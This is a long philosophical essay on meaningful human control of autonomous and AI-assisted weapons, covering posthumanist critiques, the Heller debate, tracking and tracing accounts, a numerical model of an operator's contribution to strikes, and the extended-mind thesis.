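### Impossible or only costly?

The critics conclude that meaningful human control of such systems is impossible unless armies give up the advantage of speed. They also doubt that such control would be feasible even then. The dilemma supports their conclusion but not this further doubt.

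An operator who takes twenty minutes to check forty vehicles keeps control but loses time. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on the target. An air-defence battery that has occupied the same hilltop for a week will still be there twenty minutes later, but a mobile launcher may not. An army can also reduce the number of checks by restricting the system to places with few civilian vehicles, just as a commander controls a sensor-fused munition by choosing a small area and a short time. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, points out that humans can control AI weapons in various ways, and calls for a careful taxonomy of them. The dilemma concerns only one of these ways, an operator's check of each object just before an attack.

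Control doesn't seem to require an operator to understand how the software reached its result, but the argument that checking is futile depends on that requirement. A commander who relies on a scout cannot explain how the scout's visual cortex recognises a tank, but she can ask what he saw, look for herself or send someone else. Likewise, the operator at the demonstrator needs reasons to believe that the vehicle is an SA22, and radar emissions from the same spot would give her one even if she didn't understand the neural network. This reply works only if her evidence is independent of the software, which it isn't if the "Investigate" button merely opens another picture that the same software has cropped and labelled.

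The demonstrator shows that control reduces the speed for which armies want the system. This is a problem for governments, because the working group itself says that the system would be useless without its automation. If the group is right and its members still promise informed control over every attack, they can keep that promise only by giving up the speed that armies want.

### Whose humanity?

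John Williams, a scholar of international relations, questions what "human" means in "human control". In *Locating LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), Williams (2021) argues that any account of what meaningful control is for rests on a prior assumption about what it is to live a human life. In his view, the debate assumes an idealised figure from modern Western thought who is rational, bears rights, and is white and male. Supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons share this assumption, as do lawyers, strategists and engineers. A reviewer with long experience of the UN talks told Williams that delegates discuss human control without any such prior assumptions. Williams took this comment as a sign of how deep the assumptions go.

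Williams thinks it matters because states will most probably use such weapons in poor and insecure places whose inhabitants are not white. Many of these people already know what it is like to live under drones, but participants in the debate do not count this knowledge as expertise. The inhabitants have no say over where states deploy the weapons, how the weapons work or who answers for mistakes. Williams treats this argument as separate from the claim that the weapons or the debate are neocolonial, on which he takes no position.

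The charge matters in practice when, for example, a drone operator watches men with rifles gather at a house at dusk. Someone from the district might know that men there carry rifles to weddings. Article 36 requires that the operator have enough information about the target, but it doesn't settle whose information counts as enough, and a staff officer's answer may differ from a villager's. This is a reason to improve the standard, but it isn't evidence that people in such districts reject it. A villager might well want the operator to be informed and able to stop an attack. Williams proposes research with the affected communities and does not predict what other accounts of humanity it would find.

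"Humanity" has a similar history in law. Jones sees potential in the Martens Clause of 1899, which appeals to humanity and public conscience where the treaties on war have no explicit rule. Hammerschmied and Herzog, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Making Sense of Posthuman Feminist Theory in International Law* (2023), reply that the clause's author, the Russian lawyer Fyodor Martens, used humanity to judge which states were civilised. He claimed that only Ottoman irregulars, not Russian soldiers, could have murdered women and children in the war of 1877–78. Hammerschmied and Herzog ask how Jones would distinguish the humanity she appeals to from the exclusionary humanism she criticises.

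Arvidsson doubts that lawyers can still tell "human" from "weapon", and is similarly suspicious of the categories that the law on targeting relies on. She recommends looking past these categories to the bodies and relations from which they emerge, and noticing who remains less than fully human in law. She also asks why the law of war should keep the human–weapon distinction if it no longer describes the world.

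One answer to her question is that the distinction between soldier and weapon protects people. An army may destroy an enemy weapon at any time, but it may not kill a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. If the law stopped distinguishing the soldier with the neural implant from the gun he operates, he could lose that protection. The distinction may therefore be worth keeping even if it describes the equipment badly.

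The political theorist Lauren Wilcox studies how targeting produces the bodies it is supposed only to find. In *Embodying Algorithmic War* (2017), she examines the killing of 23 people by American forces in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010. The drone crew that had followed their vehicles discussed whether some of the figures on the screen were children or adolescents, and counted others as men of military age. Wilcox argues that data and algorithms are themselves a way of giving people bodies of a certain sex, age and race, some of which then look dangerous, rather than a bodiless replacement for human judgement. The crew's vision, training and feelings were part of the same process.

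Humans were present throughout that operation, and no autonomous weapon chose the target. Wilcox's case therefore counts against the hope that a person in the loop will be a neutral observer. Better control might still have saved the people in the vehicles, for example if the crew had treated "adolescent" as a reason to wait.

### Defending the operator

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, describes weapons much as posthumanists do but defends the human agent more openly. *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021) begins by rejecting the "instrumental" view, on which technology is a neutral tool and its user is always in charge. Schwarz finds this view reasonable for a rifle but thinks it fails for a targeting system that evaluates sensor data and proposes targets within seconds. Following Hayles, she treats such a system as a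 cognitive assemblage in which the operator is one interacting element. The ethical difficulty lies more in the routine selection of targets than in the shot that follows.

One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, an American programme to help the crews of ground vehicles find and engage targets three times as fast as they can by hand. The system presents a list of "objects of interest" and a human chooses from it. An army engineer compared it to an extra soldier in the tank, and officials stress that the machine cannot fire the weapon. Schwarz thinks this reassurance overlooks how the system shapes the operator's reasoning. The operator reasons about a list she did not make, at a pace she did not set, in terms that suit the software. Although she remains in the process, her moral agency shrinks because the conditions for exercising it gradually disappear.

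Schwarz can argue that AI damages moral agency even if technology has always shaped it. Her argument only requires that some arrangements of people and machines leave more room for doubt, reflection and refusal than others, and Suchman and Weber could accept that too. Schwarz differs from them largely in emphasis. Suchman and Weber want to change the arrangement so that deliberation has a place in it, while Schwarz doubts that a person can be adequately in control of AI-supported weapons at all.

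### Are human soldiers worth defending?

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, thinks rationally, resists anger and fear, and reliably turns thought into action. Decades of psychological research show that people are biased, emotional and physically limited, especially in danger, while sensors and AI are improving rapidly. Heller therefore thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers ever have.

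Heller and the posthumanists reject the same idealised figure. Posthumanists conclude that people and machines should never have been separated, while Heller keeps them separate, compares them, and finds that the human performs worse.

The *Harvard National Security Journal* published two replies to Heller in 2025. In one, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Neil Renic (2025) say that no critic they know of relies on humans being good. They argue that people made the law of war for flawed people, and that it presupposes someone who understands what killing is and can take responsibility for it. In their view, machines lack that understanding however accurately they shoot. Schwarz and Renic accuse Heller of treating soldiers as defective robots, for instance when he says that some central requirements of the law involve "little more than object recognition".

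Schwarz and Renic also examine Heller's evidence. His figure of 94.78 per cent accuracy for object recognition comes from a company's own material, and his figure of "nearly 95%" certainty for a weapon detector comes from a promotional video for a product for shopping malls and hotels. We can't infer much about battlefield performance from either number. Schwarz and Renic add that real systems don't give the human a fair chance. They cite press reporting on Project Maven, an American targeting programme, in which a user could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

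Heller (2025) replied in the same symposium with *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He concedes that companies exaggerate and that machines may never outperform soldiers in dense cities. He would let a state use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He argues that the law itself has a "machine logic", because it mostly relies on visible signs. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever his intentions, and he surrenders by raising his hands or a white flag. Heller asks what the moral objection to machines would be if they read these signs better than soldiers and killed fewer civilians. He suspects that his critics would still reject them, and finds that position hard to defend.

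Heller is persuasive about outcomes. It would be strange to console a dead civilian's relatives by telling them that a human had misidentified him. But the other reply, by the legal scholar Marta Bo, raises a difficulty that more accurate machines would not remove. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), as quoted by Heller, Bo points out that many states are integrating AI by teaming it with people, so the pertinent question is how they configure the teams. Comparing a soldier with a machine does not answer that question.

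Heller responds that some states, such as Ukraine, will use the weapons as direct replacements, and that whether decision software hampers or enables a human team member is an empirical question. He wants humans in the loop when the weapon cannot be trusted and out of the loop when it can. This rule is sensible, but a person must still judge whether the weapon is trustworthy here, today, against this enemy. If she relies on the weapon's own reports, the same problem of control arises for her judgement. Heller's comparison could, and probably should, be extended to whole teams. It would then measure how often a team strikes the right target, but not whether anyone in the team determined the strike for reasons they understood, which is what human control means.

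### The military's own posthumanism

In *Killing in a Posthuman World*, Bourke, a historian who sympathises with posthumanism, raises the further objection that "the posthuman was spawned within the military complex." Armed forces paid for much of the research that joined bodies to machines, and American military researchers praise networks, flexibility and heterogeneity in terms that a posthumanist might use. Bourke describes how Matt Martin, an experienced pilot, retrained on the Predator drone. He could feel no wind or turbulence at the control station, but his instructor shouted that he was in that airplane and should feel it. His trainers considered him ready when they saw him crouch forward during a landing to look over the nose of an aircraft thousands of miles away.

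This looks like a clear example of a person and a machine becoming one system, and the air force regarded it as good training. Armies have practical reasons to stop treating the individual human as the centre of war. Bourke observes that the law of war presupposes an active, willing agent who can be held accountable for a lethal decision. An officer who wanted to avoid blame might welcome a philosopher's argument that agency is distributed and that no such agent exists.

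Bourke considers the liberal humanist project dead and places her hopes in Braidotti's critical posthumanism, which tries to turn the same conditions to better ends. She also notes that military posthumanism extends the human subject more than it abolishes it. Martin gained a longer reach and a new sense of balance, but he still squeezed the trigger, and he wrote that he sometimes felt like God hurling thunderbolts.

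A general and a critic may both call a drone crew an assemblage, but for different purposes. An investigator can use the word to extend an inquiry from the pilot to the people who chose the threshold, wrote the software and signed the contract. A ministry can use it to deny that anyone in particular was responsible. The claim that agency is distributed is compatible with both uses. To rule out the second, a posthumanist must also say who has to deliberate and who has to answer for the result. Suchman and Weber make such a claim when they demand human deliberation over life and death. Jones (2019), in *Cyborgs, Gods and Post-Capitalist Futures*, also recognises the danger, and uses autonomous weapons to examine the limits of posthumanism before defending a modified version of it.

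## Can there be control inside a single human–machine system?

A ministry that wants to avoid blame for a bad strike could say more than that agency is distributed. It could say that nobody was in control, because the operator and the weapon form one system and no part of a system stands far enough apart from the rest to control it. The argument behind this claim is the earlier puzzle about separateness, without the option of changing the concept of control:

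1. A person controls a machine only if the person and the machine are separate.
2. An operator and a machine that work as one system are not separate.
3. So the operator does not control the machine.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Both premises look plausible, but "separate" can mean several things.

### Testing the premises

A thermostat and a boiler belong to one heating system, yet the thermostat controls the boiler. It switches the boiler on when the room gets too cold and off when the room gets too warm. The boiler also affects the thermostat, because it warms the air around the sensor, but it can't change the setting, which determines the room's temperature. If the owner turns the dial from 20 to 22 degrees, the boiler runs until the room reaches 22. If she installs a bigger boiler, the room still settles at 22, only sooner.

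A person's arm is more closely connected to her than the boiler is to the thermostat. She controls her arm when she reaches for a cup but not when it cramps, though it is equally attached to her in both cases. Since she can gain or lose control while the connection stays the same, the connection alone doesn't rule out control.

| Meaning of "separate" | Does control require it? | Do an operator and a machine lack it when they work as one system? |
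|---|---|---|
| They belong to no common system | No; the thermostat and the boiler share one | Yes |
| Neither influences the other | No; the boiler warms the thermostat | Yes |
| They have different roles, so that one sets what the other does | Yes | Sometimes |

The sceptic needs a meaning of "separate" that control always requires and joined systems always lack. None of these meanings satisfies both conditions. If "separate" means having different roles, whether the parts of a joined system are separate depends on how people have arranged it. Even Barad's theory allows for this, since an agential cut gives the parts of one phenomenon different roles.

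The thermostat example shows only that one part of a system can control another. Human control also depends on reasons, which a thermostat can't understand. To apply this idea of control to weapons, we need to know when a person's reasons govern what a combined human–machine system does.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, looked for an answer in the debate about free will. Philosophers in that debate ask how people can control their actions if those actions have causes in their genes, upbringing and circumstances. Compatibilists reply that having causes does not make an action uncontrolled, and that what matters is the kind of process that leads to it. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a version of this view based on what they called guidance control. A person has guidance control over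 an action if the process that produces it meets two conditions:

- Reason-responsiveness: the process can recognise strong reasons for or against the action, and would adjust the action to them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances.
- Ownership: the process is the person's own. She sees that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react morally to her because of this, and she bases both beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way.

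Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, know that she ought to go out, and still stay indoors, because the process behind her behaviour doesn't respond to a reason she recognises. Control fails differently in a brainwashed person, who may respond flexibly to reasons but is guided by a process that is not his own.

The reference to other circumstances describes a disposition the process actually has, just as a glass can be brittle without ever breaking. The person need not be able to bring those circumstances about or steer the process at the last moment. If she knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she has chosen to rely on a random procedure and can't blame the coin for the result.

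### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of processes inside one person's mind or brain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include machines, interfaces and several people in the process, and turn the two conditions into requirements for the whole system. They present both as necessary for meaningful human control.

Their version of reason-responsiveness is tracking, which requires the system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". They take the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For example, a system that reports whether children are present at a target tracks that fact if it would report them when they are there and not when they aren't, so a single correct report isn't enough.

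Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the difference with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly by relying on snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs but not in the husky ones, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A targeting system could also have an excellent record because it relied on a similarly incidental feature.

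A weapon system has to track people's reasons as well as the facts. If a family arrives beside a launcher that a commander wants to destroy, she may have a decisive reason to wait. The system has to detect the family and change its behaviour as her reasons change.

The ownership condition becomes the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing, programming, deploying or operating the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. She does not have to be present when the weapon fires. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unfit to make decisions when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink when he knew he would drive.

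The requirement that one person have both kinds of understanding is stricter than it sounds. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the weapon is outside meaningful human control, even though everybody means well.

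The tracking account suits joined systems because it doesn't require a boundary between the person and the machine. As *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains, classic engineering theories emphasise the causal link between a controller and the thing controlled, whereas tracking concerns how far a system's behaviour varies with its controller's reasons. Suppose a child climbs out of the truck that a drone crew is following. The crew may hold fire because the pilot sees the child, because the software marks a small figure, or because an analyst phones them. Tracking requires that some such route work reliably, whether it runs through a person, the machine or both.

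It also means that engineers can improve control without changing the machine. A self-driving car that can't handle cyclists safely may still be under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the "system" in this framework includes the social, legal and political arrangements around a device. This system is nearly as broad as a posthumanist's assemblage, but the tracing condition still requires it to include an individual person.

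### A pilot who sees nothing

*Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) applies this wide view to a conventional air strike that the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof described. A fighter pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on an overcast night with heavy rain. Planners have identified the compound, chosen the bombs and estimated that the risk to civilians is low. The aircraft's navigation system contains the compound's coordinates. The pilot flies into the area from which the weapon can reach its target, the onboard computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot agrees. The bomb then steers itself by GPS, and the pilot does not see the compound or anyone near it.

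In this case, a human authorises the release and no autonomous weapon selects the target. Umbrello still doubts that the pilot has meaningful control, because the pilot lacks the necessary awareness of the situation. Umbrello thinks we should ask whether the military organisation as a whole has control, since specialists at several levels did most of the checking before take-off.

The wider view describes the strike better than one limited to the cockpit, but an organisation can have a sound procedure that nobody in it understands well enough to question. One office may calculate the risk to civilians with a formula, and the next may know only that the result was "low". If so, the procedure may respond to some relevant facts, but tracing fails. Umbrello's proposal therefore works as an account of human control only if some planner or commander understood what the bomb would probably do and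 accepted responsibility for it.

### Whose reasons, and which ones?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition of tracking doesn't specify whose reasons count, except that they must belong to humans. A system can ignore its operator and still be under meaningful human control if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or other people involved. The context determines which reasons are relevant and how responsive the system must be.

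Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who deliberately uses a weapon that can't comply with the law of war, to gain a military advantage from an unlawful attack. The weapon does what she wants and she understands it, so it is under meaningful human control. This seems right, since a murderer controls his knife and it would be odd if his bad intentions excused him.

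In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) finds a further ambiguity, between motivating reasons, which a person acts on, and normative reasons, which are facts that really count in favour of acting. A woman may take an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no such normative reason. An operator may want to fire at a vehicle because she believes it is a launcher when it is a bus. Her belief gives her a motivating reason to fire, but the fact that the vehicle is a bus is a normative reason not to.

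Veluwenkamp argues that the system should track normative reasons, meaning the good reasons that apply to a person. Manipulated people still act on their beliefs and desires, but they lack control because they don't respond to these reasons. A system that merely carried out its operator's beliefs and desires would have the same fault, which the theory was meant to exclude.

Kozlovski replies by asking whether a self-driving car should refuse when its owner, a gambling addict, tells it to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. He has good reasons not to go, so a car that refuses may track his normative reasons better than he does, but he no longer decides where it goes. A weapon could raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a weapon always responded correctly to the moral facts and nobody could stop it. If its designer understood it and accepted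 responsibility for it, it would seem to meet both conditions, even though nobody would determine whether it attacked on a given day.

Veluwenkamp gives part of an answer. He argues that the framework's supporters must accept agent-relative reasons, which can apply to one person but not another. My grandmother's illness, for instance, gives me a reason to visit her that a stranger doesn't have. If everybody had the same reasons, a system that tracked one person's reasons would track everybody's, and tracking could hardly show who was in control.

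Ranking reasons by how close they are to the action doesn't solve the problem either. Kozlovski discusses a proposal by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in which a driver called Lucy takes the wheel of her self-driving car and fails to slow down for an obstruction. The car takes back control because her immediate wish to drive conflicts with a more distant reason, safety. The car arguably serves Lucy better this way, but she has less power over it at that moment. We may welcome such a loss of power when a weapon refuses an unlawful order, but we shouldn't say that the person who gave the order has more control.

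Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often don't settle a choice. Someone may have good reasons to become a lawyer and good reasons to become a clarinettist, and it may be that neither career is better and the two aren't exactly equal. A commander may face the same problem when choosing between a plan that puts her own soldiers at greater risk and one that puts civilians at greater risk. A system that has to produce an answer in such cases needs a further rule, and its designers can't work out which rule to choose just by requiring the system to track reasons.

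Kozlovski also points out that the framework leaves open what "understanding" a system means. It might mean knowing how the system usually behaves, or having expert knowledge of its inner logic. Demanding expert knowledge would probably disqualify most commanders, but knowing only the usual behavior may not prepare them for unusual cases. A useful rule for weapons would probably require commanders to know where the system fails, which they can learn without being engineers.

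### Can an unsupervised weapon be under control?

Wood (2026) defends weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch, arguing in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that they can be under meaningful human control if the person who deploys them sets suitable limits beforehand. For Wood, the important distinction is between "will-extending" systems, which extend the user's will, and "will-offloading" systems, which make decisions in the user's place.

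His leading example of a will-extending system is again a thermostat. When he sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, it adjusts the heating without further input from him, but the resulting temperature is still his doing. Similarly, a commander who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of a map can deploy a weapon that carries out this intention.

Wood describes several kinds of limit on weapons. A drone that carries one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Other limits apply to where and when a weapon is used, as with sensor-fused munitions. A commander whose anti-tank weapon can't distinguish tanks from bulldozers can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night. She can also require several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks. Wood adopts Sean Welsh's distinction between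 the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop.

Wood's conclusion applies only if users know a weapon well enough to foresee what it will do and set suitable limits. He also assumes that they act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

Wood rejects the tracking condition as too strict. In his example, a colleague who might fall ill in a cold room visits him, but his thermostat doesn't detect this risk and keeps the room cold. Wood thinks he still controls the thermostat and has only failed in a duty to his colleague. The objection is partly mistaken, because tracking applies to the whole system, including an owner who can turn the dial. But Wood also considers a thermostat that its owner can adjust only in the early morning, and for the rest of the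 day nothing in that system can respond to the visitor.

The best description is probably that the owner controls the setting but can no longer control the temperature during the visit. This loss is more serious with a weapon. Suppose a commander sends an anti-tank weapon over farmland at night because the farmers will be asleep. An hour later a river floods, and the farmers drive out in bulldozers to repair a dyke. The weapon keeps searching for tanks, although her reason for choosing that hour no longer holds.

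Wood compares such mishaps with wind that blows a bullet off course. But a bullet is in the air for a few seconds at most, while the farmers have had an hour to wake up. Wood accepts that precautions will probably have to increase with the delay and distance between launch and impact. His claim is therefore convincing for a short mission in a small, well-understood area, but becomes weaker the longer the weapon searches.

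Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with Wood less than his criticism suggests. Like him, they think control does not require a person to be near the attack in space or time, and they leave open the possibility that highly autonomous weapons could remain under meaningful human control. But they doubt existing procedures would be enough. A general would have to assess, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

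Wood is more critical of decision-support software, which he considers a typical will-offloading system, although good design and training can help. The user of an unsupervised weapon has to think about targets and bystanders before launch, whereas the user of decision-support software often sees the machine's answer before she has formed her own. Wood says that if she simply defers to it, she no longer acts as an agent, even though the weapon can't fire without her.

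### How much does an approval contribute?

An invented example shows how an operator can approve every strike and still make almost no difference to who gets hit. Suppose software proposes vehicles as targets, and an operator approves or refuses each one. Two quantities describe what she contributes, both measured only for targets the machine proposes:

- *C* = P(fire | operator approves) − P(fire | operator refuses). This is her power to affect whether the weapon fires. If it fires when she approves and never when she refuses, *C* is 1. If it fires whatever she answers, *C* is 0.
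- *R* = P(approve | lawful target) − P(approve | unlawful target). This is how well her answers distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

Let *q* be the probability that the weapon fires after a refusal, perhaps because the refusal arrives too late. The probability that it fires after an approval is then *q* + *C*. Assume that these probabilities are the same for lawful and unlawful targets, so that a refusal is no more likely to be late for one than for the other. Averaging over approvals and refusals gives:

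- P(fire | lawful) = *q* + *C* × P(approve | lawful)
- P(fire | unlawful) = *q* + *C* × P(approve | unlawful)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *C* × *R*. The operator therefore makes the weapon more likely to fire on a lawful target than on an unlawful one by this amount.

Three hypothetical operators each receive 1,000 proposed targets, 900 lawful and 100 unlawful. The rubber-stamper approves 98 per cent of the lawful targets and 97 per cent of the unlawful ones. The careful operator approves 95 per cent of the lawful targets and 10 per cent of the unlawful ones. The late operator judges as well as the careful one, but only one in five of her refusals arrives in time. Every approval leads to a shot.

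| Operator | *C* | *R* | *C* × *R* | Lawful targets fired on (of 900) | Unlawful targets fired on (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamper | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 882 | 97 |
| Careful | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 855 | 10 |
| Late | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 891 | 82 |

The rubber-stamper has complete causal power, since nothing happens without his approval. A faster veto would therefore hardly help him, and a rule that only required human approval would treat him and the careful operator alike. The late operator judges well but has little causal power. She correctly refuses 90 of the 100 unlawful targets, but the weapon fires on 72 of those 90 anyway, so more training would hardly help her.

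These figures depend on the assumption about timing. Suppose unlawful targets are harder to judge, so that the late operator's refusals of them arrive in time in only one case in ten. The weapon then fires on 91 of the 100 unlawful targets instead of 82. The difference between the two probabilities falls from 0.17 to 0.08, and a single value of *C* no longer describes her power.

The product also leaves out targets that the machine never proposes and limits that someone set before launch. An unsupervised weapon has no approval step, but Wood could still be right that its user controls it. *R* measures whether the operator's answers match the lawfulness of the targets, but not whether she understands why they are lawful. She might get good results for a bad reason, like the software that recognised wolves by the snow.

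### Is the approval the operator's own?

A posthumanist can accept the arithmetic but still object to calling the approval the operator's contribution. The software selected the vehicles, cropped the pictures, printed the scores and set the pace, and this arrangement produced her answer. Crediting the proposal to the machine and the approval to her is an agential cut, because whoever assigns the credit draws the line between machine and operator.

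Work on human control supports this reply. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that the way a system presents information can bias its operator, in addition to the imposed lists and pace that Schwarz described. Wood thinks that a recommendation given before deliberation taints it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include strong nudging, along with brainwashing and manipulation, among the influences that can make a decision process no longer a person's own.

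The reply is correct about *R*. The figure of 0.85 describes an operator with a particular display, amount of training and time per vehicle. If her commander gives her a tenth of that time, her *R* may fall towards the rubber-stamper's, although she is the same person. An army therefore can't secure control just by recruiting conscientious people.

It also exposes a weakness in the measure. Suppose 95 per cent of the lawful targets and 10 per cent of the unlawful ones have a score above 80. An operator who ignores the pictures and approves everything above 80 will also have an *R* of 0.85. The table would list her as careful, but she has only passed on the machine's judgement. To tell the two operators apart, an investigator could show each lawful and unlawful targets with the same score. The careful operator would still refuse more of the unlawful ones, while the operator who follows the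 score would treat them alike.

An operator's approval may still be her own even when something outside her has shaped it. Compatibilists accept that decisions have causes outside the person. Training in the law of war shapes her approvals, and so does a scout's radio report that he can see children in the vehicle. These influences make her answer depend more on what is in the vehicle. A display that leads her to approve whatever it shows makes her answer depend less on what is there, and so makes her less responsive to reasons.

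Moving the cut also doesn't remove the difference between the operators. If we count the careful operator and her display as one unit, that unit still refuses 90 of the 100 unlawful targets, and the weapon doesn't fire on them. The people in those vehicles are much safer than they would be with the rubber-stamper. Similarly, the person in Bohr's example can decide how to hold the stick but not whether it will hit a step.

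Redrawing the line can still affect who has human control. If the display manipulates the operator so strongly that her answers are no longer her own, then under the tracing condition we look to whoever set the pace or designed the screen. That person may understand the system and accept responsibility for it. If nobody does, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

An office, a contract and other software shaped the designer's decisions as well, so a posthumanist could repeat the objection. But the objection applies to every decision, including that of a soldier with a rifle, whose instructors taught him when to shoot. It therefore can't explain why a screen with forty vehicles and a ten-second limit should worry anyone more than the rifle does. Suchman and Weber do worry about such systems, and they want to arrange people and machines so that people can deliberate. To do that,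 they need to be able to tell whether the operator's judgement makes a difference in a given arrangement.

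## Does a device that becomes part of a person's mind take control from them?

So far the operator and her display have been separate things, one influencing the other. According to the extended-mind thesis in the philosophy of mind, a device can become part of its user's mind. The display's work would then be part of the operator's own thinking, and it is less clear what it would mean for the display to take control from her.

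### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and walks there too.

Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, since people have many beliefs they aren't currently thinking about. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They imagine a Twin Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake and therefore walks there. The two men have different beliefs, although they are physically identical from the skin inwards.

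The argument relies on a rule that Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, calls the Parity Principle. Under this rule, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside the head. For example, players of the computer game Tetris fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in the mind takes about a second, but choosing and pressing the rotation button takes about 300 milliseconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If an implant did the same job inside the skull, we would count it as part of their thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to exclude the button.

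Not every useful object qualifies. The notebook has four features that make it a clear case:

1. Otto always has it, and rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the fourth, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them, for example through subliminal perception.

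### A larger person

The extended mind thesis resembles posthumanism, and Clark and Chalmers cite Suchman's photocopier study in support of it. But Braidotti's posthuman subject, as Pasandi and Pasandi describe it, does not exist before its relations with other people and things, whereas Otto does. He wants to see the exhibition, and the notebook becomes part of his mind by serving his purposes. He is still the one person at the centre of this larger mind, and nobody claims that the notebook wants anything.

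If a device becomes part of a person's mind, it may extend the person's control rather than reduce it. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) describe a taxi driver who has learned her city through a navigation app. She is very competent with the app and would be nearly lost without it. They adopt a distinction between an extended agent, written A[E], in which a person A has absorbed a device E, and a collective agent, A+E, in which two agents work together. The driver is an extended agent because the app has no autonomy, so there is no second agent for her to share control with.

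The philosopher Keith Butler objected that the brain always has final control, so external things can't be part of the mind. Clark replied that this test would exclude much of the brain as well. If only the frontal lobes had final control, Inga's stored memories would not be part of her mind either.

This is a good reply about minds, but it also means that something can be part of a mind without controlling anything. Inga's memory supplies the address but doesn't determine whether she goes out. Making a display part of the operator's mind therefore wouldn't by itself give her control or take it away, because that depends on what the display does there.

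### The conditions applied to a display

An operator might use a display that labels vehicles, like the demonstrator with its 83 per cent, and an AI assistant that answers her questions in writing. During a shift, she never acts without the display. Leaving it behind when she goes home needn't stop it from being part of her mind during the shift, because Clark and Chalmers would count a memory module plugged into the brain as part of the mind for as long as it was plugged in. They admit there might be a problem if Otto's notebook were often missing when he needed it. An enemy who jams the data link can cause this problem for the operator. The assistant may also depend on a distant server, and New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who extend their minds into online AI services become vulnerable if those services are unavailable.

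The display is easier to consult than a notebook because the label appears before the operator asks for it. With the assistant, she has to ask a question first, and the answer may vary with her wording.

The condition of past endorsement is harder to satisfy. Otto chose what to write down, but the operator has never seen this vehicle or its label before. Neither device stores her beliefs the way Otto's notebook stores his, except for items such as a list of protected sites that she has read and accepted. Clark leaves this condition out of his later list. It seems too strict for a device that works more like an eye than a memory, because people don't approve in advance of what they see.

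*Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* compares Gustav, who recognises paintings with the help of a head-worn display, with Frida, who recognises them from memory. We can describe the two in the same terms only if the processes behind their behaviour are similar enough in function, and a good targeting display might pass this test too. However, if we drop the requirement that a person must have consciously endorsed information in the past for it to count as a belief, anyone who can alter the device can also alter what its user believes.

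### When trust is a failure

The remaining condition, automatic endorsement, conflicts with the demand for meaningful human control. Clark writes that information from the resource "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny", and excludes Google on a mobile phone for this reason. An operator who accepts every label the way Otto accepts the entries in his notebook is rubber-stamping them, which Article 36 and others regard as a failure. If she examines each label carefully, she exercises control, but the display no longer meets Clark's condition for being part of her mind.

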